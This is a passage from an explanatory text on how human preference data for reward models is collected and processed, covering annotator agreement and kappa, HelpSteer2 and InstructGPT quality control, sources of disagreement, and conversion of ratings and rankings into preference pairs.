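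GPT-5.1 wrote a rubric for each training task. Ordinary programs check almost every item, and an AI judge decides only whether a response is a refusal. The reward is mainly a weighted average of the four scores, with weights that depend on the type of request:

| Score | Weight for benign requests | Weight for sensitive requests | Weight for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
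| Information given to tools | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Final response | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Helpfulness | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

With these weights, the label on a request can decide which answer scores higher. The painkiller question needs no tools, so only the last two rows apply. With the benign weights and the invented scores from earlier, the answer with limits gets 0.90 and the refusal 0.23. If someone labelled the question harmful, helpfulness would have zero weight and the refusal would win by 1.0 to 0.9.

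Loye and colleagues trained three models. They measured risk as the average over four safety tests, and usefulness with a separate test of ordinary tool use:

| Model | Risk before | Risk after | Tool use before | Tool use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 15.9% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 24.8% | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | 28.2% | 68.4% | 71.0% |

The tool-use test measures over-refusal only indirectly, in that a model that declined ordinary tasks would do badly on it. Both Qwen models lost a few points, so they may have become slightly less useful as they became safer. Leaving helpfulness out of the reward for Qwen3-8B lowered its tool-use score by another 2.1 points and made it slightly safer. The training data may also make models more cautious, since 2,000 of the 2,353 tasks were harmful and only 118 were benign.

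For comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on fixed preference pairs made from the responses with the highest and lowest rubric scores. The model's average risk fell to 11.8%, less than half the figure for RUBAS. But its tool-use score was 0.2%, because it mostly repeated text or failed to use its tools.

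## How far do annotators agree, and what happens when they do not?

In the invented sky example, two annotators gave Response A a 3 for helpfulness and the third gave it a 2. Whether they agreed depends on the measure, because only one of the three pairs of annotators gave the same score, yet all three thought the response was fairly good.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same judgment. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Suppose two annotators each pass 90% of responses for safety, each choosing at random without reading the responses. They will both pass a response 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of responses.

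Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two safety annotators agreed on 91% of responses, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, their kappa would be only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

Ratings on a scale need a further refinement, because a 3 is much closer to a 4 than a 0 is. Quadratic-weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, which is the squared gap between the two scores divided by the largest possible squared gap. On a five-level scale from 0 to 4, a one-step disagreement costs 1/16, two steps cost 4/16, three steps cost 9/16 and four steps cost 1. Then:

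κ = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

The chance penalty comes from pairing every score one annotator gave with every score the other gave, regardless of which response it was for. These invented scores show how the result can differ from raw agreement:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second response | 3 | 2 | 3 |
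| Third response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth response | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Annotators 1 and 2 match on only two of the four responses but differ by one step on the other two, so their weighted kappa is 0.875. Annotators 1 and 3 match on three responses but score the fourth at opposite ends of the scale, so their weighted kappa is 0.2.

### How often annotators agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. For comparison, they cite an earlier summarisation project in which the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every judgment had been a forced choice between two responses, with a 50% chance of agreeing by luck, 72.6% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45. The actual kappa may differ because these annotators could mark ties.

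Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *RMB*, a test of reward models, that annotators agreed 70% of the time on which response was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was more harmless. Three students judged each pair of responses and could not choose a tie. If the 70% is an average over pairs of annotators, all three agreed on the more helpful response only about 55% of the time.

These figures also depend on how difficult the items are. Zhou and colleagues had two AI models compare each pair repeatedly. Human agreement was 66% where the models' judgments were least consistent and 79% where they were most consistent. A project can therefore report higher agreement by using pairs with a more obvious winner.

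### How HelpSteer2 raised its agreement

Wang and colleagues published the weighted kappa for each HelpSteer2 criterion at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

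After the initial collection, the researchers and Scale AI clarified the guidelines on points that had caused confusion, including whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account and how to score helpfulness when a prompt is unclear.

Three annotators first rated each task. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the task, and the researchers kept only the three sets of ratings that agreed most closely. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others.

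For the final dataset, the researchers dropped any task on which the remaining three annotators still differed by more than 2 points on the helpfulness of either response. This removed about 10% of tasks.

Across all stages, the researchers and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations. Tasks had 3.41 annotators on average. If that average counts everyone who rated a task, keeping three per task and dropping a tenth of the tasks would discard only about a fifth of the annotations. Most of the other discarded annotations presumably came from annotators whose work Scale AI rejected.

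Coherence has a low kappa partly because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Nearly all responses scored close to 4 on coherence, so two annotators would usually give similar scores by chance, and even small differences lower kappa considerably. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests that annotators typically differed no more on coherence than on helpfulness, although the kappa for helpfulness is almost twice as high.

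### Better judgment or selection?

The final rise in agreement on helpfulness, from 0.706 to 0.791, came entirely from removing the tasks with the largest disagreements, without re-rating any responses. This step accounts for about a quarter of the total increase.

The earlier rise from 0.465 to 0.706 combines the effects of clearer guidelines, which can improve people's judgments, and of keeping the closest three of five ratings, which raises agreement even if nobody judges any better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) applied similar filters to annotators' direct comparisons of HelpSteer2 responses, and kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 without any new judgments.

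Agreement on complexity and verbosity provides some evidence of real improvement. The last filter used only helpfulness scores and hardly changed agreement on these two criteria. If the closest three annotators were also chosen mainly by their helpfulness scores, that step would have had little effect there either. The rise in agreement on verbosity from 0.342 to 0.536 would then have come mostly from clearer guidelines and a better pool of annotators, though "better" partly means more inclined to agree with everyone else.

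Selecting the scores that agree most can also keep the wrong ones. Suppose five people rate Response B, which says the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. Three find it clear and concise, don't check the explanation, and give it 3, 3 and 4 for helpfulness. The other two look up the real cause and give it 0 and 1. Keeping the closest three scores discards those of the two annotators who were right, and the false answer enters the dataset with an average of 3.3 and very good agreement. This could easily happen, since Hosking and colleagues found that annotators missed many errors, especially in confident responses.

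Even so, the quality control may well have been worthwhile. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 picked the better response 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the first HelpSteer dataset, which had only one annotator per response. HelpSteer2 also had stronger and more varied responses, so better agreement can't explain the whole improvement.

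### Screening, control items and reviews

OpenAI screened candidate annotators for InstructGPT by having them flag sensitive text and rank responses, then comparing the results with its researchers' own. The cut-off was about 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, with a cut-off of about 6. OpenAI also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, because it could not legally hire by demographic group.

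The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test. Screening may still have been useful, because its main purpose was to find people who could recognise sensitive content.

NVIDIA relied more on training. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an English assessment followed by a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. HelpSteer2's screening was largely the same. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later dataset whose annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, software experience to judge code, or fluency in the language concerned. They also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, which gives a reviewer something to check.

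Once work begins, a project can mix in control items, which are tasks whose correct answer the researchers already know. Hosking and colleagues' mismatched responses were control items, since anyone paying attention should have rated them lower. Researchers can also look for suspicious patterns, as Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) did in *DICES Dataset* when they removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing far too quickly or giving every conversation the same label. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but they are much less likely to catch a careful annotator who believes a false claim.

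### Annotators who use AI

In September 2026, Cox reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI to do the work. One contractor said this happened "all the time". Another, who admitted using AI for "a little boost", shared what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the authenticity of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

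The contractors who review others' work are expected to spot AI use. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools as unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. They must not tell the person what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

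Most of these clues are in written critiques. If an annotator only picks A or B, the reviewer has few clues besides the annotator's speed.

Agreement measures can make it harder to notice when annotators copy their answers from a chatbot. An annotator who picks at random will disagree with others often enough for someone to notice, but two annotators who copy from the same chatbot will agree with each other more than two people normally would. Keeping the three closest ratings could then favour the copied answers over an independent judgment.

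### Disagreement that is not error

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined annotators' individual judgments in HelpSteer2, including the disputed tasks that its creators had dropped, and in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

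Without filtering, the weighted kappa for preferences was 0.389 in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in MultiPref. The HelpSteer2 figure isn't directly comparable with the published 0.791, because Zhang and colleagues used the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores instead of the scores themselves.

They then read a sample of diverging pairs from each dataset and classified the likely causes. A pair could have more than one:

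| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in the first person, while the other displays a command prompt and asks what to do next. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so careful annotators could disagree.

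Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because they inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators. Nearly any two responses differ in length, so a careless choice between them can look like a difference in taste. Classifying the disagreements also takes judgment, and the three authors who checked the classification agreed with each other at a kappa of just under 0.6.

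A filter based on the size of a disagreement can't separate tasks that are too subjective from those where annotators missed something important. Wang, Zeng and colleagues dropped the most disputed pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference and gave both as possible reasons for such disputes.

### Whose judgment counts

Values and culture can also divide annotators, particularly on safety. For the first set in DICES, Aroyo and colleagues had every rater judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Removing 19 unreliable raters left 104 people in the United States, spread across racial, age and gender groups. The raters answered yes, no or unsure to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and political content. A second set of 990 conversations had raters in both India and the United States.

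Agreement within groups varied by race, but the ranking of groups depended on the measure. On a standard reliability measure, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did. On measures of how concentrated the votes were, White raters agreed more and multiracial raters less. These results show that a single agreement figure can hide differences between groups, but not that everyone in a group thinks alike.

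With more than 100 votes per conversation, researchers can see a split that a normal project would miss. Suppose 40% of potential annotators consider a response unsafe. A majority vote among three people chosen at random will label it unsafe about 35% of the time and safe about 65%. Either label looks equally definite in the dataset, even though it depends on which three people were chosen.

Expertise doesn't eliminate disagreement. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analyzed MultiPref, in which two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled every pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups still gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

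These differences cancelled out in Jha's ranking of the six models in the dataset, which was the same for both groups. But Jha calculated that changing the annotators would alter a ten-model ranking about 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so the differences could affect it too, although Jha did not test this.

PRISM, another dataset from 2024, can't show how often people disagree about the same response because, as Jha explains, it assigns only one participant to each conversation.

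Developers rarely choose annotators to represent a chatbot's users. HelpSteer2's annotators all lived in the United States. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, said their method aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

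Some evidence suggests that those annotators had similar preferences. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the annotators. The models predicted those annotators' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time. But OpenAI had selected the annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers, so the result may not hold for a broader population.

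### Majority vote or the full distribution

The usual approach is to merge several judgments into one label by majority vote or averaging. Another version gives some annotators more influence than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that assumes each pair has an unobserved true preference. It estimates how likely each annotator is to give each possible answer, depending on what the true preference is. The method alternates between updating these estimates and updating its estimates of the true preferences, so an annotator who often contradicts the likely true preference has less influence.

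This makes sense for factual errors, and it could reduce the damage from a contractor who chooses at random. But if people want different things, there may be no single true preference to recover. An annotator who consistently likes short answers could look unreliable in a group that likes long ones.

The alternative is to keep the distribution of judgments, meaning the share of annotators who gave each one. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats this distribution as what an AI judge should predict, since people can weigh values such as safety differently even when they follow the same instructions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for datasets to include each annotator's individual labels. It compares this to a court that issues a binding ruling by majority vote but also records the dissenting opinions.

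Merging annotators' labels can make a reward model overconfident about pairs of responses they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on merged HelpSteer2 ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed on average by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and by 1.34 points when they had strongly preferred opposite responses.

They also compared ways of using the labels. One reward model learned from the majority label for each pair, and another learned from every annotator's label as a separate example. A third predicted an average reward for each response and how widely people's opinions of it would vary. The researchers measured how often each model favoured the response an annotator had chosen, and how well it identified strongly disputed pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

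| Training | Accuracy, MultiPref | Disputed pairs, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Disputed pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Every label separately | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

A model that outputs one number cannot represent a split opinion, so keeping every label was not enough by itself. Predicting the spread of labels helped with disputed pairs without reducing accuracy, though 0.615 is still far from reliable.

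A developer who knows that a pair is disputed still has to decide what the chatbot should do. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing such cases from training or handling them specially. They note that some developers prefer a fixed policy, such as asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request. If the developer uses only the average reward, the larger group's preference will usually win, much as in a majority vote.

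## How are ratings turned into preference pairs?

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, but annotation forms often produce something else, such as rankings or scores, which the developer has to convert. They can split a ranking into pairs, subtract one response's rating from the other's, or have annotators compare two responses directly and then simplify their answers. These methods can give different labels for the same two responses.

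### Splitting a ranking

A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs (6 for four responses, 36 for nine), because each response pairs with *K* − 1 others and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 training prompts, which gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, including ties.

Sorting nine responses is much less work than making 36 separate comparisons, but it doesn't produce 36 independent judgments. An annotator who misreads the prompt can get most of the pairs wrong at once.

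The overlap between pairs also caused the reward model to overfit when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The model learned the training examples too closely and predicted new ones worse after a single pass through the data. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so the model could learn from the same response in eight separate updates during that pass.

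The researchers solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, a unit of data that the model learns from in one update. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, and the training algorithm uses those scores for all 36 comparisons. This stopped the overfitting and greatly reduced the computation, since handling the pairs separately would mean scoring each response eight times. The researchers also averaged over each prompt's pairs, so a prompt with 36 pairs didn't count more than a prompt with six.

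Although the form encouraged ties, Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs before training. If an annotator ranked one response first, tied two for second and put one last, the ranking gave five pairs instead of six. The standard training formula needs a winner in each pair, so it can't use ties.

### Subtracting ratings

If annotators scored each response on several criteria, the developer first has to weight the criteria. With weights that add up to 1, the gap between Responses A and B is:

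gap = *w₁*(*a₁* − *b₁*) + *w₂*(*a₂* − *b₂*) + … + *w_n*(*a_n* − *b_n*)

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the two responses' scores on criterion *i*. A wins if the gap is positive, B wins if it is negative, and they tie if it is 0. The size of the gap can serve as the preference strength.

The sky example needs no weights if the developer uses only helpfulness, which is already an overall judgment. Response A, which is accurate but runs to 120 words instead of 80, averages 2.67 across the three annotators. Response B, which keeps to the limit but says that the sky reflects the sea, averages 1.33, so A wins by 1.33 points.

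Now suppose the form had asked only about accuracy and instruction-following, and that A scored 4 and 2 while B scored 0 and 4. If *w* is the weight on accuracy, the gap is 4*w* − 2(1 − *w*), or 6*w* − 2:

| Weight on accuracy | Response A | Response B | Gap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.50 | 1.00 | +2.50 | A |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 | A |
| 33.3% | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | Tie |
| 25% | 2.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | B |
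| 10% | 2.20 | 3.60 | −1.40 | B |

The false answer scores higher whenever accuracy has less than a third of the weight. A developer could set the weight that low by accident, since a rubric with one criterion for accuracy and three for different kinds of instruction gives accuracy only 25% if all four are weighted equally.

One safeguard is for the developer to discard any pair whose scores differ by less than a set minimum. If the minimum is 1 point, A wins the sky pair when accuracy has at least half the weight, B wins when it has a sixth or less, and the developer discards the pair when the weight is in between. A modest change in the weights is then more likely to remove a pair than to reverse it. But the developer ends up with less data, and with fewer of the close calls that a reward model might most need to learn from.

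### Comparing the responses directly

Annotators can avoid this arithmetic by choosing between the two responses directly. Lambert notes that some early RLHF work recorded preference strength on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. But developers commonly reduce such answers to a win or loss before training the reward model.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected human preferences on a four-option scale for *AlpacaFarm*, a system for testing ways of learning from feedback. Annotators could call either response "better" or "slightly better", but couldn't mark a tie. The "slightly better" options were for marginal differences, such as those between responses that differed only in punctuation, and the guidelines asked annotators to use them as little as possible. About 18% of the labels were "slightly better". For training, the researchers merged these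 with "better", so marginal preferences counted as much as clear ones. They published the finer labels for others to use.

How much this matters depends on whether slight preferences are reliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test. Participants compared responses written with and without access to personal information about them, and ten returned three days later to judge the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. Switching to "about the same" counted as a change, so 58.6% is somewhat further above chance than it would be with only two options. With so few cases, the difference between the two rates could also be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested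 their reward model only on "much better" pairs, which left 291 of the 821 judgments that had passed quality checks. This filter is the equivalent, for direct comparisons, of requiring a minimum gap between ratings.

Treating strong and slight preferences alike matters less when the aim is to rank whole models. *Command A* (2025), a report from the AI company Cohere, describes how annotators scored two responses from 1 to 5, optionally tagged common faults, and then compared the responses on a five-point preference scale that included a tie. Cohere counted any preference, strong or slight, as a win and each tie as half a win. The extra options made annotators more confident in their answers, but using the full preference scale didn't change the ranking of the models. Averaging over hundreds of prompts can hide errors in individual pairs.

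### From seven options to 7,118 pairs

The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset shows how heavily annotations can be filtered before they become training data. Annotators first rated two responses on the usual HelpSteer2 scales. They then chose one of seven options to compare the responses and justified the choice in writing. Six options formed a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero; −1 and 1 meant that the preferred response was only slightly better. The seventh option was for pairs in which both responses were too bad for a preference to be meaningful.

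The scale has no 0. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop annotators from sitting on the fence and make them look closely at small differences. They asked for three to five annotators per task, then converted the labels as follows:

1. Remove any "neither response is valid" labels.
2. Keep the three labels closest to one another.
3. Drop the task if those three labels span more than 2 points.
4. Average the three labels, round to the nearest whole number, and drop the task if the result is 0.

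The table applies these steps to four sets of labels. The top row is for the sky example, with A as Response 1, the next two are the researchers' own examples, and the last is invented:

| Labels | Closest three | Span | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, −2 | −3, −2, −2 | 1 | −2.33 | Response 1 wins, strength 2 |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1.33 | Dropped for its span |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | Dropped because it rounds to 0 |
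| −2, −2, −1, 2, 3 | −2, −2, −1 | 1 | −1.67 | Response 1 wins, strength 2 |

Individual annotators could not choose a tie, but their combined ratings could in effect produce one. With ratings of −3, −1, 2 and 3, the annotators disagree about the winner and most of them feel strongly, so the researchers couldn't confidently estimate a true preference. With −1, −1 and 1, a majority vote would have made Response 1 the winner, but Wang and colleagues considered an average so close to zero too weak and likely to add noise to the training.

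Together, the limits on span and on averages near zero ensure that when a surviving pair has three labels, all three favour the same response. If three labels disagree about which response is better but span no more than 2 points, each must be −1 or 1, so their average rounds to 0 and the pair is excluded. As with HelpSteer2's ratings, though, keeping only the closest three labels can hide disagreement, as it does in the last row, where two annotators preferred Response 2.

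The limit on span removed 10% of tasks, and 22% of the rest averaged out to 0. That left 7,118 pairs, of which 6,766 were for training and 352 for validation (checking the model during development). These figures imply a starting total of about 10,000 tasks, so roughly three in ten produced no pair. The earlier filtering had already raised weighted kappa to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878.

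A slight lean towards Response 2 remained. Before the zeros were removed, it won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured whichever response they read last. Response 2 also had the higher helpfulness score more often, by 39.3% to 33.9%, so subtracting ratings wouldn't have avoided the lean. Cohere shuffled the order of responses in its evaluations to prevent such a bias.

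### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

In early experiments, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA made pairs from the existing HelpSteer2 ratings. They found the results "comparatively lackluster" for training a reward model on pairs, though they published no figures. They suspect that annotators who rate responses individually aren't thinking about which is better. Two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though most people would prefer one of them.

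Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this more directly. They took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model, and recruited 26 annotators through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen rated the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. The other 13 saw the responses in pairs and chose a winner or "equal". Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them. They then converted the ratings into preferences and compared the two sets:

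| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same winner | 27.3% |
| Both gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Ratings tied, comparisons gave a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings gave a winner, comparisons tied | 17.5% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

In the paper's text, the disagreement is 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the AI judge in the study. The tables imply the reverse, so the two figures seem to have been swapped. Either way, most disagreements involve a tie in one format. The preference reverses between formats in 14.2% of all pairs.

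When the ratings and the comparisons both produced a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time. If a developer had subtracted these ratings and dropped the ties, only 46% of the resulting labels would have matched the comparisons. Another 30% would have been ties in the comparisons, and the remaining 24% would have had the opposite winner.

But different people supplied the ratings and the comparisons, and people disagree even when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side chose "equal". The score was 62.7%. The same rule gives 63.1% for the table above (40.6% plus half of 45.0%), so the two formats agreed with each other about as well as annotators using a single format did. The format probably made some difference too, because each side of the table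 combines three people's judgments, which should cancel out some random error. But it is unlikely to explain most of the 59.4% disagreement.

Ratings and comparisons from the same model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, still disagreed on 58% of pairs, which is better evidence that the format matters. However, only 8.9% were reversals, and the rest involved a tie in one format.

The annotators' explanations suggest that people may check a response against the instructions when rating it alone, but look for whatever sets two responses apart when comparing them. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people and gave a long list of rules, which both responses broke. The raters gave Response 1 an average of about 4 and Response 2 only 2, and mostly listed the rules each had broken. Two out of three people who compared the pair chose Response 2, one because it "manages to make a riddle out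 of it" while Response 1 was "kind of boring".

### Why HelpSteer2-Preference found much closer agreement

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the annotators' preferences and the difference in helpfulness scores. When annotators strongly preferred one response, the scores differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases, so subtracting one score from the other would have worked well for these pairs.

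Subtracting scores would have done worse on close pairs. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. About 27% of tasks had equal scores, so subtraction would have missed a usable preference in roughly 12% of all tasks. In another 7.4%, it would have produced a preference where the comparisons averaged out to none. In total, about 20% of tasks were tied by one method but not the other, compared with 45% in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

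The designs explain much of the difference. HelpSteer2's annotators rated both responses and then compared them within one task. Someone who has just given A a 3 and B a 1 is unlikely to say that B is better, even if they might have rated the two differently on different days. Rating two responses in sequence also makes the scores themselves partly comparative. Bansal and colleagues found a hint of this. When they collected new ratings with both responses on screen, these disagreed with the one-at-a-time ratings on 58% of pairs.

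NVIDIA also removed the most disputed tasks and used responses from a variety of models, whereas every response in the earlier study came from Alpaca-7B and many pairs were probably close in quality. The studies also used different statistics. A correlation stays high if a pair has a 1-point gap in ratings but an average comparison score of 0, while a count of exact matches records a mismatch. The 0.90 correlation is therefore close to a best case for subtracting ratings, and it is weak evidence that the method will work for a developer whose ratings come from different people on different days.

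Bansal and colleagues also tried training on converted ratings, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They trained one reward model on direct comparisons and another on pairs made from ratings, after discarding the 57.4% of pairs whose ratings tied. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses to each of 553 prompts. When the picks were compared directly with an older OpenAI model's responses, the comparison-trained model's picks won 47.3% of the time and the rating-trained model's won 45%. When they were judged by ratings, the order reversed, with 42% for the comparison-trained model and 46% for the rating-trained one. These differences are small, but similar patterns appeared in several versions of the experiment. The rating format seems to influence the reward model even after the ratings are converted into pairs. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same format may therefore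 overestimate the benefit.

### Which format is better?

Wang and colleagues interpret preferences between equally rated responses as judgments too fine for a five-level scale to express. But people who are forced to choose may instead be picking based on something trivial.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked four AI judges to assess responses only on how well they followed a prompt's formatting instructions. The responses followed all the instructions equally well. When the judges scored them separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. When the judges compared them directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though a tie was an option.

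Tripathi and colleagues then took responses that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, without changing the facts. This reversed about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of preferences based on scores. Scoring still identified responses that had broken an instruction after an assertive rewrite, so the scores weren't simply too coarse to register anything. The study tested only models, so it is unclear how far this applies to people, though Hosking and colleagues found that human annotators are also drawn to confident responses.

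An experiment with human experts favours comparisons over ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, they had the same people judge the same items in both formats. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 and compared pairs within three categories, making 45,900 comparisons in all.

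The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they were based on comparisons rather than ratings. Kendall's *W*, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons did better in 14 of 15 combinations of category and quality, and their advantage remained when the researchers used the same number of judgments from each format. The advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities. A likely reason is that a strict expert and a generous one can agree on which of two paintings is better even if they score each painting differently.

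However, comparisons alone couldn't show whether the winning painting was good. Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on as fixed points, then placed the others on the 1-to-5 scale according to the comparisons. Two standard ways of calculating scores from the comparisons differed by an average of 0.282 points without these fixed points and 0.157 with them.

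The results are reasonably consistent, although judging a painting is not much like checking a chatbot's claims, and closer agreement doesn't make a judgment correct. Comparisons are better for ranking similar responses, but they may give too much weight to small or irrelevant differences. Ratings are better for deciding whether a response meets a standard. Collecting both, as NVIDIA did, costs more but lets a developer check one against the other.

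### What a preference pair leaves out

Three annotators judging the sky example on the HelpSteer2-Preference form would enter 30 ratings (each rates two responses on five scales), three preference labels and three written justifications. The resulting training example contains the prompt, the two responses and a label marking A as preferred, perhaps with a strength of 2.

A preference pair doesn't record why one response was preferred. Response A gave the true explanation, but it was twice as long as Response B and broke the word limit. From this pair alone, a reward model could just as well learn that longer responses are better. Other pairs may not correct the mistake. Dubois and colleagues found that annotators preferred the longer response 62% of the time, and a response containing a list 69% of the time. But Bansal and colleagues found no difference in length between preferred and rejected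 responses, so the risk varies between datasets.

The preference pair also leaves out the criteria and their weights. If the developer gave accuracy only 25% of the weight, B would win, and the pair would look the same as one in which B was correct. A reader of the dataset couldn't tell that a different weighting would have reversed the label.

The strength of a preference also doesn't show how good either response is. A gap of 2 points could separate an excellent response from a mediocre one, or a mediocre one from a useless one. The NVIDIA procedure excludes labels where annotators judged both responses too bad to be valid, so the pairs don't record those failures.

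Researchers can recover some of the lost information by inferring from people's choices which criteria mattered. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model proposed criteria that might explain the choices in pairs with known winners. Automatic scoring, partly by an AI judge, then compared the responses in each pair on about a dozen of these criteria, and a statistical model found the weights that best predicted people's choices. This model correctly predicted new participants' choices 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without the learned criteria and weights. The weights describe what mattered on average across 291 pairs, not why a particular person chose a particular response. If annotators cared about something missing from the list, its influence may be attributed to a listed criterion that tends to accompany it.

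## How does a reward model learn from pairs and scores?

From thousands of preference pairs or ratings, a reward model has to learn to score responses that nobody has judged.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

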